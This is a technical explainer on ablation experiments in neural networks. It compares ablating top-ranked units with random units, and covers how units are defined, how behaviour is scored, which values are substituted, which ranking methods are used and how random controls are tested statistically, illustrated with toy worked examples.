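# Concentration of causal effect in neural networks: ablating the top-ranked units versus random units

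## What does ablating the top k units measure?

Ablating part of a neural network means replacing its output with an uninformative value and running the network again to see what gets worse. Researchers use ablation to find out which parts of a trained network a behaviour depends on, because training produces millions or billions of numbers with no explanation of what each one is for. If the behaviour gets worse when a part is ablated, that part had some causal role in it.

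A large network has too many units for anyone to test every combination, so researchers commonly score each unit's importance, switch off the k highest-scoring units together, and compare the effect with that of switching off k random units. Often the top-ranked units account for most of the damage and the random ones for almost none, which researchers take as a sign that the behaviour is concentrated in a few places. How strongly the comparison supports this conclusion depends on how they define a unit, how they score the behaviour, and what value they substitute for each unit they switch off.

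### Units

A *unit* is any part of a network that a researcher can switch off separately. A transformer, the design behind current language models, has several kinds of unit. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each one, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to that vector, first through attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and then through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector independently.

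A *residual-stream dimension* is one coordinate of the running vector. An *attention head* is one of several lookups that run in parallel inside a layer's attention step, each with its own pattern of tokens to draw on. The MLP stretches the vector to several times its width, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and projects the result back down. An *MLP neuron* here is one entry of the stretched vector just before the down-projection. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, prefer this spot to the MLP's output because they hypothesize that applying a function to each entry separately encourages single entries to correspond to something meaningful. Older papers call any coordinate of a hidden vector a neuron.

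A *learned feature* comes from a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which researchers train to rewrite the original network's activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is a feature, and ablating it means changing how much of it goes into the sum.

The counts differ greatly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, lists the dimensions of the 8-billion-parameter version, and the totals below are products of those dimensions.

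| Unit | Per layer | Whole model (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 32 | 1,024 |
| Residual-stream dimension | 4,096 | 4,096, or 131,072 if each layer counts separately |
| MLP neuron | 14,336 | 458,752 |
| Learned feature, one dictionary per layer | 32,768 or 131,072 | about 1 million or 4.2 million |

The architecture determines the first three rows, while whoever trains the dictionaries chooses the last. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 dictionaries on Llama 3.1 8B, at four sites in each layer and in two sizes. Token position also affects the count. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token, so for a five-token sentence, the 458,752 neurons become about 2.3 million items that could be ablated. "A hundred neurons" can therefore mean quite different fractions of a model.

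Some units have roles simple enough to state in a sentence. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) describes an MLP neuron in Google's Gemma 2B (layer 13, neuron 2069) that pushes the output towards plural verb forms when its activation is positive and singular forms when it is negative.

### The score and the effect of a set

That neuron comes from the example used here, subject-verb agreement. A language model should continue "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular in both cases.

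There are several ways to score this. Accuracy counts the sentences on which the model gives the correct verb the higher probability. Loss measures how improbable the correct word was, so it goes up as performance gets worse. The most common choice in this kind of work is the *logit difference*, which is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one. A logit is the raw number that a model outputs for each word in its vocabulary before converting them into probabilities. The logit difference equals the difference between the two verbs' log probabilities, because converting logits to log probabilities subtracts the same constant from both.

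Write m for the score, with higher meaning better, and S for a set of units. The *effect* of the set is the fall in the score when the researcher ablates all its members together:

E(S) = m(intact model) − m(model with S ablated)

(If the score is a loss, the sign is reversed.) In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) give an example from pythia-1b, a small open model. On sentences like the one about the key, the intact model has an average log-probability difference of 3.48, or typical odds of about 32 to 1 for the right verb. When they ablated a set of 18 neurons and one attention head, the difference fell to 0.76, or odds of about 2 to 1. So E(S) is 2.72, or 78% of the intact score.

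A researcher who measured only accuracy could easily have missed this. On a sentence where the difference drops from 3.48 to 0.76, the right verb still scores higher, so accuracy doesn't change.

### What goes in place of the activation

Switching off a unit means replacing its activation with another number, which can be chosen in several ways. *Zero ablation* uses 0. *Mean ablation* uses the unit's average activation over a dataset. *Resample ablation* uses the unit's activation on another input, picked at random. *Counterfactual ablation* uses its activation on an input deliberately paired with the original, such as the same sentence with "keys" instead of "key".

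An idealised version of the number-sensitive neuron has equal and opposite activations for singular and plural subjects, and adds 1 to the score on every sentence. The measured effect of ablating this same neuron depends on the method. Zero ablation lowers the score by 1. Mean ablation does too if the dataset has equally many singular and plural subjects, since the average activation is then 0. Counterfactual ablation lowers the score by 2, because the neuron now favours the wrong verb and subtracts 1 instead of adding 1. Resampling has no effect when the random sentence's subject has the same number and lowers the score by 2 when it does not, so the drop averages 1 but varies a lot between samples.

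Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of replacing a unit's value. The replacement *deletes* the information that the unit carried about the input, which is what the researcher wants to measure. It can also *spoof* the later layers, either by making them process the input as if it were a different one, as in the counterfactual case, or by contradicting what the other units carry, so that the later layers receive a combination that never came up in training.

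This second kind of spoofing is the usual worry about zero ablation. Suppose a unit's activation stays near 6 on every input, slightly higher for plurals and slightly lower for singulars. The later layers were trained with that background of 6. Setting the unit to 0 removes the variation that distinguishes plurals from singulars, but it also shifts everything downstream by an amount that no real input ever produced, so the model may fail for reasons unrelated to agreement. Mean ablation keeps the background, along with whatever else all the sentences in the dataset have in common, so using a mean over agreement sentences removes only what varies among them.

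Li and Janson propose *optimal ablation*, which replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average. A random replacement that carries no information about the current input can't do less, because its expected damage is an average over constants, each at least as damaging as the best one. Any extra damage under zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore be spoofing. Li and Janson measured this extra damage in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. Most of the damage under zero ablation was therefore not due to lost information. The components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and the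 extra damage may be smaller for single neurons.

A researcher must find the best constants by a separate optimisation, and they change with the set of ablated units, so most ranked-ablation experiments use zero or the mean instead. The mean can be the worse of the two. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that clamping units to their mean did more damage in image classifiers than clamping them to zero, probably because their networks used a function that outputs 0 for every negative input, which makes 0 an ordinary value for a unit.

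### The experiment, step by step

With these choices made, the experiment runs as follows.

1. Choose a behaviour, a score and a set of inputs. Arora and colleagues used 300 sentence pairs to find the important units and 40 others to test them.
2. Give every unit an importance score. The rule that does this is the *ranking method*, and the next section describes the main ones.
3. Sort the units. The k with the highest scores form the *top-k set*.
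4. Ablate the top-k set and record its effect.
5. Draw k units by chance, ablate them in the same way and record the effect of this *random control*. Repeat with fresh draws and average.
6. Compare the two effects, then go through the steps again for other values of k, often 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

The random control tests whether ablating any k units would do as much harm as ablating the top k. A stricter version, the matched control, draws only units that resemble the top k in some respect, such as their layer.

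Suppose a toy network has six units that contribute 5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to a score of 10, and that these contributions add, so ablating a set of units lowers the score by the sum of their contributions. Ablating the top two units lowers the score by 8. Each unit appears in a third of random pairs, so ablating a random pair lowers the score by a third of the total on average, or about 3.33.

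| k | Top-k effect | Average random effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 8 | 3.33 | 4.67 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 6.67 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 9.8 | 8.33 | 1.47 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The effects of random pairs vary widely around the average. Six of the fifteen possible pairs contain neither of the two big units and have effects between 0.5 and 1.5, while one is the top pair itself. A single random draw is therefore a poor control.

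Suppose instead that all six units contributed equally. Any two would carry 3.33, and the gap would vanish at every k below six as well. It would also vanish, on average, if the contributions stayed uneven but the ranking method ordered the units arbitrarily. So a gap between the curves requires both uneven contributions and a ranking that reflects them. When there is no gap, we can't tell from the experiment alone which of these was missing.

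### Removing the set and keeping only the set

The ablations described so far remove the top-k set and leave the rest of the network running, which tests whether the set is *necessary* for the behaviour. Ablating every unit outside the set instead tests whether the set is *sufficient*.

A unit can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, or the reverse. If two units carry the same signal and either one is enough, removing one does not change the score, so neither looks necessary even though each is sufficient alone. If two units work only in combination, removing either destroys the behaviour, but keeping only one does not produce it.

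Researchers who trace *circuits*, the subnetworks responsible for particular behaviours, have a standard pair of measures for this. Arora and colleagues take them over from earlier work, including that of Marks and colleagues in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). Let C be the set under test and let m(C) be the score when only C keeps its real activations and the researcher ablates everything else. Write C̄ for all the units outside C, M for the intact model and ∅ for the model with every unit ablated. Then, with all scores averaged over the test inputs:

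Faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Completeness(C) = [m(C̄) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the full score on its own, and a completeness of 0, because none of the score remains when the circuit is removed. The name "completeness" is confusing, since a *low* number means the circuit is complete.

Completeness and faithfulness can both be written in terms of ablation effects. If U is the set of all units, completeness equals 1 − E(C)/E(U), and faithfulness equals 1 − E(C̄)/E(U). For the top two units of the toy network, faithfulness is 0.8 and completeness is 0.2. They sum to 1, as they always do when effects are additive. For either of two units, the sum is 2 if the units are interchangeable and 0 if they work only in combination. A sum far from 1 therefore indicates that the units interact and that adding up their separate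 effects will be misleading.

Yao and colleagues don't use the keep-only test, pointing out that it is hard to say what "everything else" should include, particularly for a single component. Their sufficiency test replaces the set's activations with those from the partner sentence and leaves the rest of the model alone. If the set controls agreement, the model should now favour the wrong verb. In pythia-1b the average difference went from +3.48 to −2.29. The partner sentence gives −3.48, so the swap covered 83% of the distance. This shows that the set can change which verb the model favours when the rest of the model is intact, which is a weaker claim than that the set can produce the behaviour without the other units.

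### Where the method comes from

Before artificial networks existed, neurologists and physiologists already used this idea to infer what a brain region does from what a patient or animal loses when that region is damaged. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, note that silencing single neurons in a living brain is technically difficult. Silencing a single unit in an artificial network is easy, and the experimenter can record every other unit at the same time.

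Two 2018 papers drew wide attention to cumulative ablation, though both are now dated because neither studied transformers. Morcos and colleagues switched off growing numbers of units in image classifiers, in random order, and found that networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true ones. They also tested whether units that respond mainly to one class of image matter more. The correlation between this selectivity and the damage from ablation was only 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in a larger one for photographs, so selectivity would have been a poor basis for ranking units. Zhou and colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) that individual units do matter for specific classes, although overall accuracy largely hides this.

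In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues ablated ranked neurons in recurrent translation models. They trained several models on the same task and ranked a neuron highly if some neuron in another model had closely correlated activations. Zeroing the top 50 neurons, 2.5% of the total, lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. They also tested how well a classifier could identify parts of speech from the English translation model's activations when only some neurons were kept. The classifier was 93.5% accurate with all neurons, 69.8% with only the top tenth, and 15.8% with only the bottom tenth.

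Both tests compared the top-ranked units with the bottom-ranked units rather than with a random draw, which makes the difference look larger. In the six-unit network, the bottom pair has an effect of 0.5. The top pair's effect is 16 times that, but only 2.4 times the average for a random pair.

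## How are the units ranked?

Different ranking methods can put different units of the same network in the top-k set, so the measured effect of ablating that set may depend on the method. Some methods use only a unit's weights, while others use the network's score under many combinations of ablated units.

Researchers measure how much computation a ranking method needs by counting passes through the network. A *forward pass* runs the network from input to output and gives the activation of every unit. A *backward pass* runs from the score back towards the input and gives every unit's *gradient*, the rate at which the score rises as that unit's activation rises. The table shows the passes needed to score all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on one pair of sentences, such as the key/keys pair. In a real experiment, most of these numbers are multiplied by the number of pairs.

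| Ranking method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | 0 | 0 |
| Mean activation | 2 | 0 |
| Selectivity | 2 | 0 |
| Weight coupling × activation change | 2 | 0 |
| Activation difference × gradient | 2 | 1 |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | about 11 | 10 |
| Ablating each neuron singly | about 459,000 | 0 |
| Greedy search for a set of 100 | about 46 million | 0 |
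| Shapley values, 1,000 random orderings | about 459 million | 0 |

The first three methods rank units by the network's weights or activity, not by how the score would change if a unit's activation changed. The other methods measure or estimate that change. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, also separate "causation-based" methods from the rest, because a neuron can encode a concept without affecting the model's predictions.

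### Scores that only observe

An MLP neuron adds to the residual stream by multiplying its activation by a fixed vector of outgoing weights, w. The *weight norm* is the length of that vector:

‖w‖ = √(w₁² + w₂² + …)

Barrett and colleagues report that the sum of the absolute weights, a measure closely related to the weight norm, was among the best signals of importance for pruning, the deletion of units to make a network smaller. However, pruning aims to preserve everything the network does. The weight norm does not depend on the input, so it ranks the neurons identically for subject-verb agreement and for arithmetic. It can also rank first a neuron that is inactive on all the sentences under study.

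*Mean activation* corrects the second fault. It averages the size of the activation a over N inputs:

(1/N) × Σ |a(x)|

A neuron with a high mean activation can have small outgoing weights, in which case it adds little to the residual stream. It can also be equally active on singular and plural subjects, in which case the model can't use its activation to choose between a singular and a plural verb.

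*Selectivity* measures whether the activation differs between two conditions. One common version is Welch's t-value. With ā for the average activation in a condition, s² for its variance and n for the number of inputs:

t = (ā₁ − ā₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

The t-value measures how reliably the two averages differ, not how much they differ. With 100 plural and 100 singular sentences, a neuron that averages 6.1 on plurals and 5.9 on singulars, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each condition, has a t-value of 14.1. A neuron that averages 5 and 1, with a standard deviation of 4 in each condition, has a t-value of only 7.1, although the difference between its averages is twenty times as large.

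Morcos and colleagues used a different index for their image classifiers. It compares a unit's average activation on its favourite class, μ(max), with its average on all other classes, μ(other):

selectivity = [μ(max) − μ(other)] / [μ(max) + μ(other)]

The index runs from 0, for a unit that responds equally to everything, to 1, for a unit that responds to a single class. It reverses the order of the two neurons above, giving 0.02 to the first and 0.67 to the second. A paper that ranks units by "selectivity" therefore has to state its formula.

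Another observational method trains a simple classifier to predict the condition from all the activations together, then ranks the units by the classifier's weights. Sajjad and colleagues point out that this ranking depends on the penalty used in training. A penalty on the absolute weights (L1) leaves a few units with large weights and sets most to zero, whereas a penalty on the squared weights (L2) spreads the weight over groups of units that carry similar information. The choice of penalty can therefore make the same information look concentrated or spread out, even before any ablation.

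### Why a selective unit may have no effect

The selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues poorly predicted the damage from ablating a unit. Many highly selective units did almost no harm when ablated. The researchers found a similar result with mutual information, which also credits a unit for carrying a little information about many classes.

This can happen in several ways. Later layers may give the unit little weight, so its signal barely affects the output. Other units may carry the same signal, so removing this one changes little. The unit may also track something that merely accompanies the behaviour. For example, a neuron that responds to the word "keys" separates plural from singular sentences perfectly if the word appears in every plural sentence in the dataset and in no singular one, even if other neurons determine the verb form.

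Two objections to the finding concern how Morcos and colleagues measured damage. First, as mentioned earlier, Zhou and colleagues replied that overall performance hides a unit's importance for specific classes. But Barrett and colleagues report that the correlation between selectivity and damage stayed weak, with a magnitude of about 0.22, even when damage meant the largest accuracy drop in any single class. Second, units may be redundant. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that ablating many units together suggested a benefit from selectivity that single-unit ablation had not shown, perhaps because units compensate for one another. It also cites a study in which ablating units tuned to edge orientation hurt accuracy more than ablating untuned ones, so the kind of selectivity also seems to matter.

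Ablation can only show what a trained network relies on. To test whether networks need selective units at all, Leavitt and Morcos penalized class selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks do not need to learn class selectivity and that it sometimes makes them worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity does appear to help during the first epochs. This work covers only image classifiers and one type of selectivity, so a t-value may still be useful for ranking neurons in a language model. But the results show that a researcher who ranks neurons this way must test the ranking by ablation rather than assume that selective units are important.

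### Scores that estimate an effect

The cheapest estimate still needs no backward pass. A model computes the logit difference between "is" and "are" from the final residual stream, by measuring how far the stream points along a particular direction, d. The product of d and a neuron's outgoing weights, c = d · w, is the amount by which one unit of activation pushes the model directly towards "is". Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, multiply this *coupling* by the change in the neuron's activation between an input and an altered version of it. If a is the activation on the original input and r the activation on the altered one, the score is:

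c × (a − r)

A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the alteration and pushes the output in the relevant direction. The formula measures only a neuron's direct effect on the output. If a neuron in an early layer acts by activating neurons in later layers, that effect counts toward the later neurons' scores.

A gradient covers the indirect routes too. Let r now stand for whatever value the researcher plans to substitute for the activation, and g for the unit's gradient on the original input. The method known as *attribution patching* estimates the effect of ablating the unit as:

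(a − r) × g

The estimate would equal the exact effect if the score changed in a straight line as the activation moved from a to r. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that the estimate can miss important units in two situations. In the first, the unit feeds a step that has *saturated*, meaning small changes in its input no longer change its output. This happens, for example, when an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token. The gradient is then close to zero, even though replacing the activation would have a large effect.

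A toy network with three units shows how much this can matter. The researcher uses zero ablation, so r = 0. The score is the sum of the units' contributions. Unit A contributes 0.1 times its activation, and unit B contributes 0.5 times its activation. Unit C's activation is capped at 1 and then multiplied by 3.

| Unit | Activation | Gradient | Activation difference × gradient | Exact effect of ablation |
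|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Activation ranks the units A, B, C, the gradient estimate ranks them B, A, C, and exact ablation ranks them C, B, A. The first two methods take less compute than exact ablation, and both rank A and B as the top two. Ablating that pair lowers the score by 2.3, while ablating a random pair lowers it by 3.53 on average, because two of the three possible pairs contain C. A poor ranking can thus do worse than chance even when one unit accounts for more than half of the score.

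Kramár and colleagues found that the gradient estimate can also miss units whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a unit raises the score by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, giving 4.95 instead of 4.5, the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the true effect. To address cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. For saturated attention, they recalculate the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what comes afterwards.

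Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to the change. How sharply the response curves at the unit itself told them very little. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). They therefore add a correction term, where H is the second derivative of the score with respect to the activation:

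(a − r) × g + correction, where the correction for a single number is −½ × (a − r)² × H

The minus sign appears because the formula estimates a fall in the score. The correction requires a second backward pass, and the whole calculation takes about three times as much computation as a single backward pass. The correction would not help with unit C, whose response is flat at an activation of 2, so H is also zero there. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split the path from a to r into steps and correct each one. Using five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B.

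*Relevance patching*, or RelP, keeps the cost of plain attribution patching but changes the gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace g with a coefficient ρ from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that divides the output score among the units of each layer in turn:

(a − r) × ρ

Researchers compute ρ by running an ordinary backward pass with some quantities held constant, including the attention weights, the factor by which each layer rescales the residual stream, and the ratio of an activation function's output to its input. In the toy network, the cap reduces C's activation from 2 to 1, a ratio of 0.5. Holding that ratio constant gives C a score of 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3, which is correct.

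Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model had to pick the correct name from two. For the outputs of whole MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for the plain gradient and 0.956 for RelP. Arora and colleagues applied RelP to single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and found that it gave better circuits than integrated gradients in almost all their settings.

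RelP has limitations too. It holds the attention weights constant, so a unit whose only role is to change which tokens a later head attends to gets a score of zero. It also halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two signals. If the signals are 2 and 3, their product is 6, and the ordinary gradient would credit 6 to each, or 12 in total. Halving credits 3 to each, which gives the correct total, but zeroing either signal would remove all 6.

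*Integrated gradients* deals with saturation by averaging the gradient over several points between r and a:

(a − r) × average gradient at n points on the line from r to a

For unit C, the gradient is 3 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 1.5, and multiplying by 2 again gives the exact effect of 3. This works for any unit as long as only that unit's activation moves along the path and n is large enough. But using a separate path for each unit takes at least as much computation as ablating each one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes a version that takes less, which moves the whole input from one sentence to the other in five steps and scores all the units together. Every other unit then changes along the way too, so the result is no longer the exact effect of ablating one unit. Arora and colleagues needed 10 backward passes where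 RelP needed one, and Zhang and Wang put the computation for models of 8 billion parameters or more at about 25 GPU-days per task. Li and Subramani found only a weak correlation (0.36) between these scores and RelP's, so the extra computation doesn't settle the ranking.

### Ablating units singly and in combination

Ablating each unit on its own removes the approximation. The score is the effect of a set with one member:

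E({u}) = m(intact model) − m(model with u ablated)

Ablating each unit separately takes many runs. With the 300 sentence pairs that Arora and colleagues used for ranking, scoring every MLP neuron of Llama 3.1 8B would take about 138 million forward passes. Kramár and colleagues count each neuron separately at each token, which gives 2.7 billion neurons for Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, on a 1,024-token prompt. They recommend ranking by the gradient estimate first and then ablating only the units near the top of the list. This removes overrated units from the list, but a unit like C, with an estimate of 0, would never be ablated.

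Ranking units by their individual effects misses redundancy, even when those effects are exact. Suppose units P and Q carry the same signal, which adds 6 points to the score, and either unit alone is enough to deliver it. A third unit, R, independently adds 2 points. Ablating only P or only Q has no effect, so the ranking puts R first, although P and Q together account for three quarters of the score.

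*Shapley values* address this by testing each unit in many different contexts. The formula comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings fairly among its members. For a network with n units, write m(S) for the score when only the units in S keep their real activations. The Shapley value of unit u is:

φ(u) = (1/n) × Σ [m(S ∪ {u}) − m(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain u, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. An equivalent procedure is to start with every unit ablated, restore the units one at a time in random order, and record how much the score rises when u is restored. The Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders. P is restored before Q in half of the orders and raises the score by the full 6 points in those orders, so P and Q get 3 each, while R gets 2.

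The values always add up to the difference between the intact score and the score with everything ablated, but they don't show how units interact. If P and Q added their 6 points only when both were present, each would also get a value of 3, but ablating either one would remove all 6 points.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the score of every subset of units, and each additional unit doubles the number of subsets. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) therefore sampled random orders of the units. It skipped the parts of each order where too few units were present for the network to work, and stopped sampling a unit once that unit was clearly inside or outside the top k. In an image classifier with 2,976 filters (the counterparts of neurons in such networks), most filters then needed fewer than 10,000 samples instead of roughly 100,000.

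They also ranked the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a larger classifier, and tested the ranking with mean ablation. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 38% without the top 10 filters and to 8% without the top 20, while removing 20 random filters left it unchanged. In tests on four individual classes, the Shapley ranking was better than weight norm, activation norm or single-unit ablation at finding filters whose removal damaged performance. The models were small by current standards, and running tens of thousands of forward passes per unit is still impractical for the neurons of a large language model.

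### Units that support and units that oppose

Most of these scores can be positive or negative. With the formulas above, a positive score means the unit supports the behaviour, so ablating it should lower the network's score. Ablating a unit with a negative score should raise the network's score, because the unit opposes the behaviour. Ghorbani and Zou found opposing units in a classifier that judged gender from photographs of faces and made many errors on Black women. Switching off the filters with the most negative Shapley values raised its accuracy on Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%.

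A ranking by absolute size ignores the sign, so it mixes units that raise a score with units that lower it. Suppose four units contribute 5, −4, 3 and −1 to a score, and their contributions add. Ablating the top-ranked unit lowers the score by 5, but ablating the second as well, the unit at −4, reduces the total fall to 1. A signed ranking would pick the units at 5 and 3, for a fall of 8.

Liu and colleagues ran into this problem when they ranked neurons only by the unsigned change in activation. Ablating 50 neurons had less effect than ablating 10, which they attribute to the additional neurons pushing in the opposite direction and partly cancelling the effect of the rest. Additional neurons with no influence would have left the effect unchanged. Liu and colleagues argue for including the coupling c because its sign shows which way a neuron pushes. But their final ranking uses the absolute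 value of the product, so two neurons that push equally hard in opposite directions still get the same rank. Multiplying by c does filter out neurons whose activation changes a lot without influencing the answer.

A unit's effects can also cancel across inputs. A neuron that always pushes towards "is" helps on singular sentences and hurts on plural ones, so its average effect may be zero. To avoid overlooking such units, Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of the estimated effect on each pair of prompts before averaging. This suits their aim of finding every component with a large influence in either direction. It is the wrong choice for testing how much damage ablating k units can do, because it also selects units that work against the correct answer, and ablating those reduces the damage.

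### The k best units and the best set of k

The best set of k units is the set S of size k with the largest joint effect E(S). When effects add, ranking the units by their exact single effects finds this set, but when units interact, the top-k set can differ from it. In the example with P, Q and R, exact single-unit ablation ranks R first and leaves P and Q tied. The top pair is therefore R with either P or Q, and ablating it lowers the score by 2. The best pair is P and Q, with an effect of 6. The average effect over all three pairs is 3.33, so the top pair from an exact single-unit ranking has a smaller effect than a random pair does on average.

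*Greedy search* takes some interactions into account. It starts with the unit that does the most damage, then repeatedly adds the unit u that makes E(S ∪ {u}) largest, where S is the set chosen so far. Each addition requires testing all the remaining units again, so choosing 100 neurons takes about 100 times as much computation as ranking them once. Greedy search also misses the best pair in this example because it starts with R. Neither P nor Q then adds anything on its own, so the search reaches the full effect only at k = 3. Beam search, which keeps several candidate sets at each step, would find the pair if P or Q were among its starting candidates. Sajjad and colleagues mention beam search and clustering similar neurons before ablation as ways around the problem, but warn that all such approximations can miss the best group.

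Testing every set of units would find the best one, but the number of sets grows too fast as the sets get larger. The MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B form about 105 billion pairs. There are about 3.3 × 10²³ ways to choose ten of its 1,024 attention heads, and testing them all at a million ablations per second would take about 10 billion years. Sajjad and colleagues describe the search for the best group as NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. The measured effect of ablating a top-k set is therefore only a lower bound on the largest effect that ablating k units could have. If the measured effect is small, the behaviour may still depend on a few units that the ranking method did not select together.

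## Why do random sets do so little, and which comparison is fair?

Ablating 50 random units in a large network usually does almost no damage, mainly because they are a tiny share of the network and so, on average, carry a tiny share of the effect. This holds whether the behaviour depends on a few units or on all of them equally, so the small effect of ablating random units is not evidence of concentration.

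### The average effect of a random set

Suppose that effects add, as in the six-unit network earlier. Write N for the number of units, e(u) for the effect of ablating unit u alone, and T for the sum of e(u) over all units. A random set of k units contains any given unit with probability k/N, so unit u adds (k/N) × e(u) to the set's effect on average. Summing over all units gives:

average effect of a random set = kT/N

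Only the total T appears in the formula. How the network divides T among its units makes no difference.

Suppose two networks each have N = 10,000 and T = 5, and we ablate k = 50 units in each. In the concentrated network, 50 strong units contribute 0.08 each, and the other 9,950 together contribute the remaining 1.0. In the even network, every unit contributes 0.0005.

| | Concentrated network | Even network |
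|---|---|---|
| Effect of the top 50 | 4.0 (80% of T) | 0.025 (0.5% of T) |
| Average effect of a random 50 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Top 50 ÷ random 50 | 160 | 1 |

The average random effect is the same in both. The evidence of concentration is that the top 50 carry 4.0 out of 5.

The ratio between the two effects can also be large when the top set accounts for little of T. When effects add, the ratio equals the top set's share of T divided by its share of the units. If the top 50 were 0.5% of the units and accounted for only 5% of T, ablating them would still do ten times as much damage as ablating a random 50.

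The random control measures the damage that ablation does regardless of which units it hits, and this damage can be large. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used 500 sentence pairs to pick the top 1% of units for each of several grammatical contrasts, then tested them on 500 other pairs. Mean ablation lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average for the top units and by 5.82% for random ones. Without the control, a reader would have credited the whole 7.88% to the units' role in grammar.

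Effects in real networks do not always add. Ablating only one unit of a redundant pair, like P and Q earlier, has no effect, so the pair adds nothing to T. Ablating a random set that contains both units does harm. A random set of 50 units out of 10,000 contains a given pair only about once in 40,000 draws, so one such pair barely raises the average damage for small sets. But large random sets can do far more damage than kT/N predicts, as an example below shows.

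### How many random draws are enough?

The average of 0.025 hides a skewed distribution. In the concentrated network, about 78% of random sets contain none of the 50 strong units.

| Strong units in the random set | Share of random sets | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8% | 0.005 |
| 1 | 19.6% | 0.085 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 0.165 |
| 3 or more | 0.2% | 0.245 or more |

Most draws therefore have about a fifth of the average effect. A researcher who makes three draws has a 47% chance of missing the strong units every time, and would then report that the top 50 units do about 800 times as much damage as random units, when the true figure is 160. In the even network, every draw has an effect of exactly 0.025. So researchers can learn about concentration from the spread of many random draws, but not from their average.

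A similar problem occurred in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), which treats whole layers as units. Some random sets of six layers included critical early layers, so the damage varied widely across only five draws. On average, removing random layers did more damage than removing the selected ones.

The number of draws also limits how strong a statistical claim can be. Suppose a researcher makes m random draws, and b of them have an effect at least as large as the top-k set's. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, a paper written for genomics, give the correct p-value as:

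p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

If the top-k set were just another random set, it would be equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places when all the effects are ranked. It would come first with probability 1/(m + 1), so that is the lowest possible p, which is 0.25 with three draws, 0.05 with 19 and 0.01 with 99. Using b/m instead would give zero whenever no draw matches the top set, which can't be right because the top set is itself one of the sets that a random draw could produce.

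Experiments often use three random sets for comparison. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), the experimenters ablated 26 learned features in Llama 3.3 70B that they associated with the model correcting itself after an intervention had pushed it off course. Self-correction fell sharply, while ablating three random sets of 26 features produced no fall. The contrast is suggestive, but a test based only on rank gives a p-value of 0.25, because the chosen set is one of just four. Three similar results also give little information about the tail of a skewed distribution.

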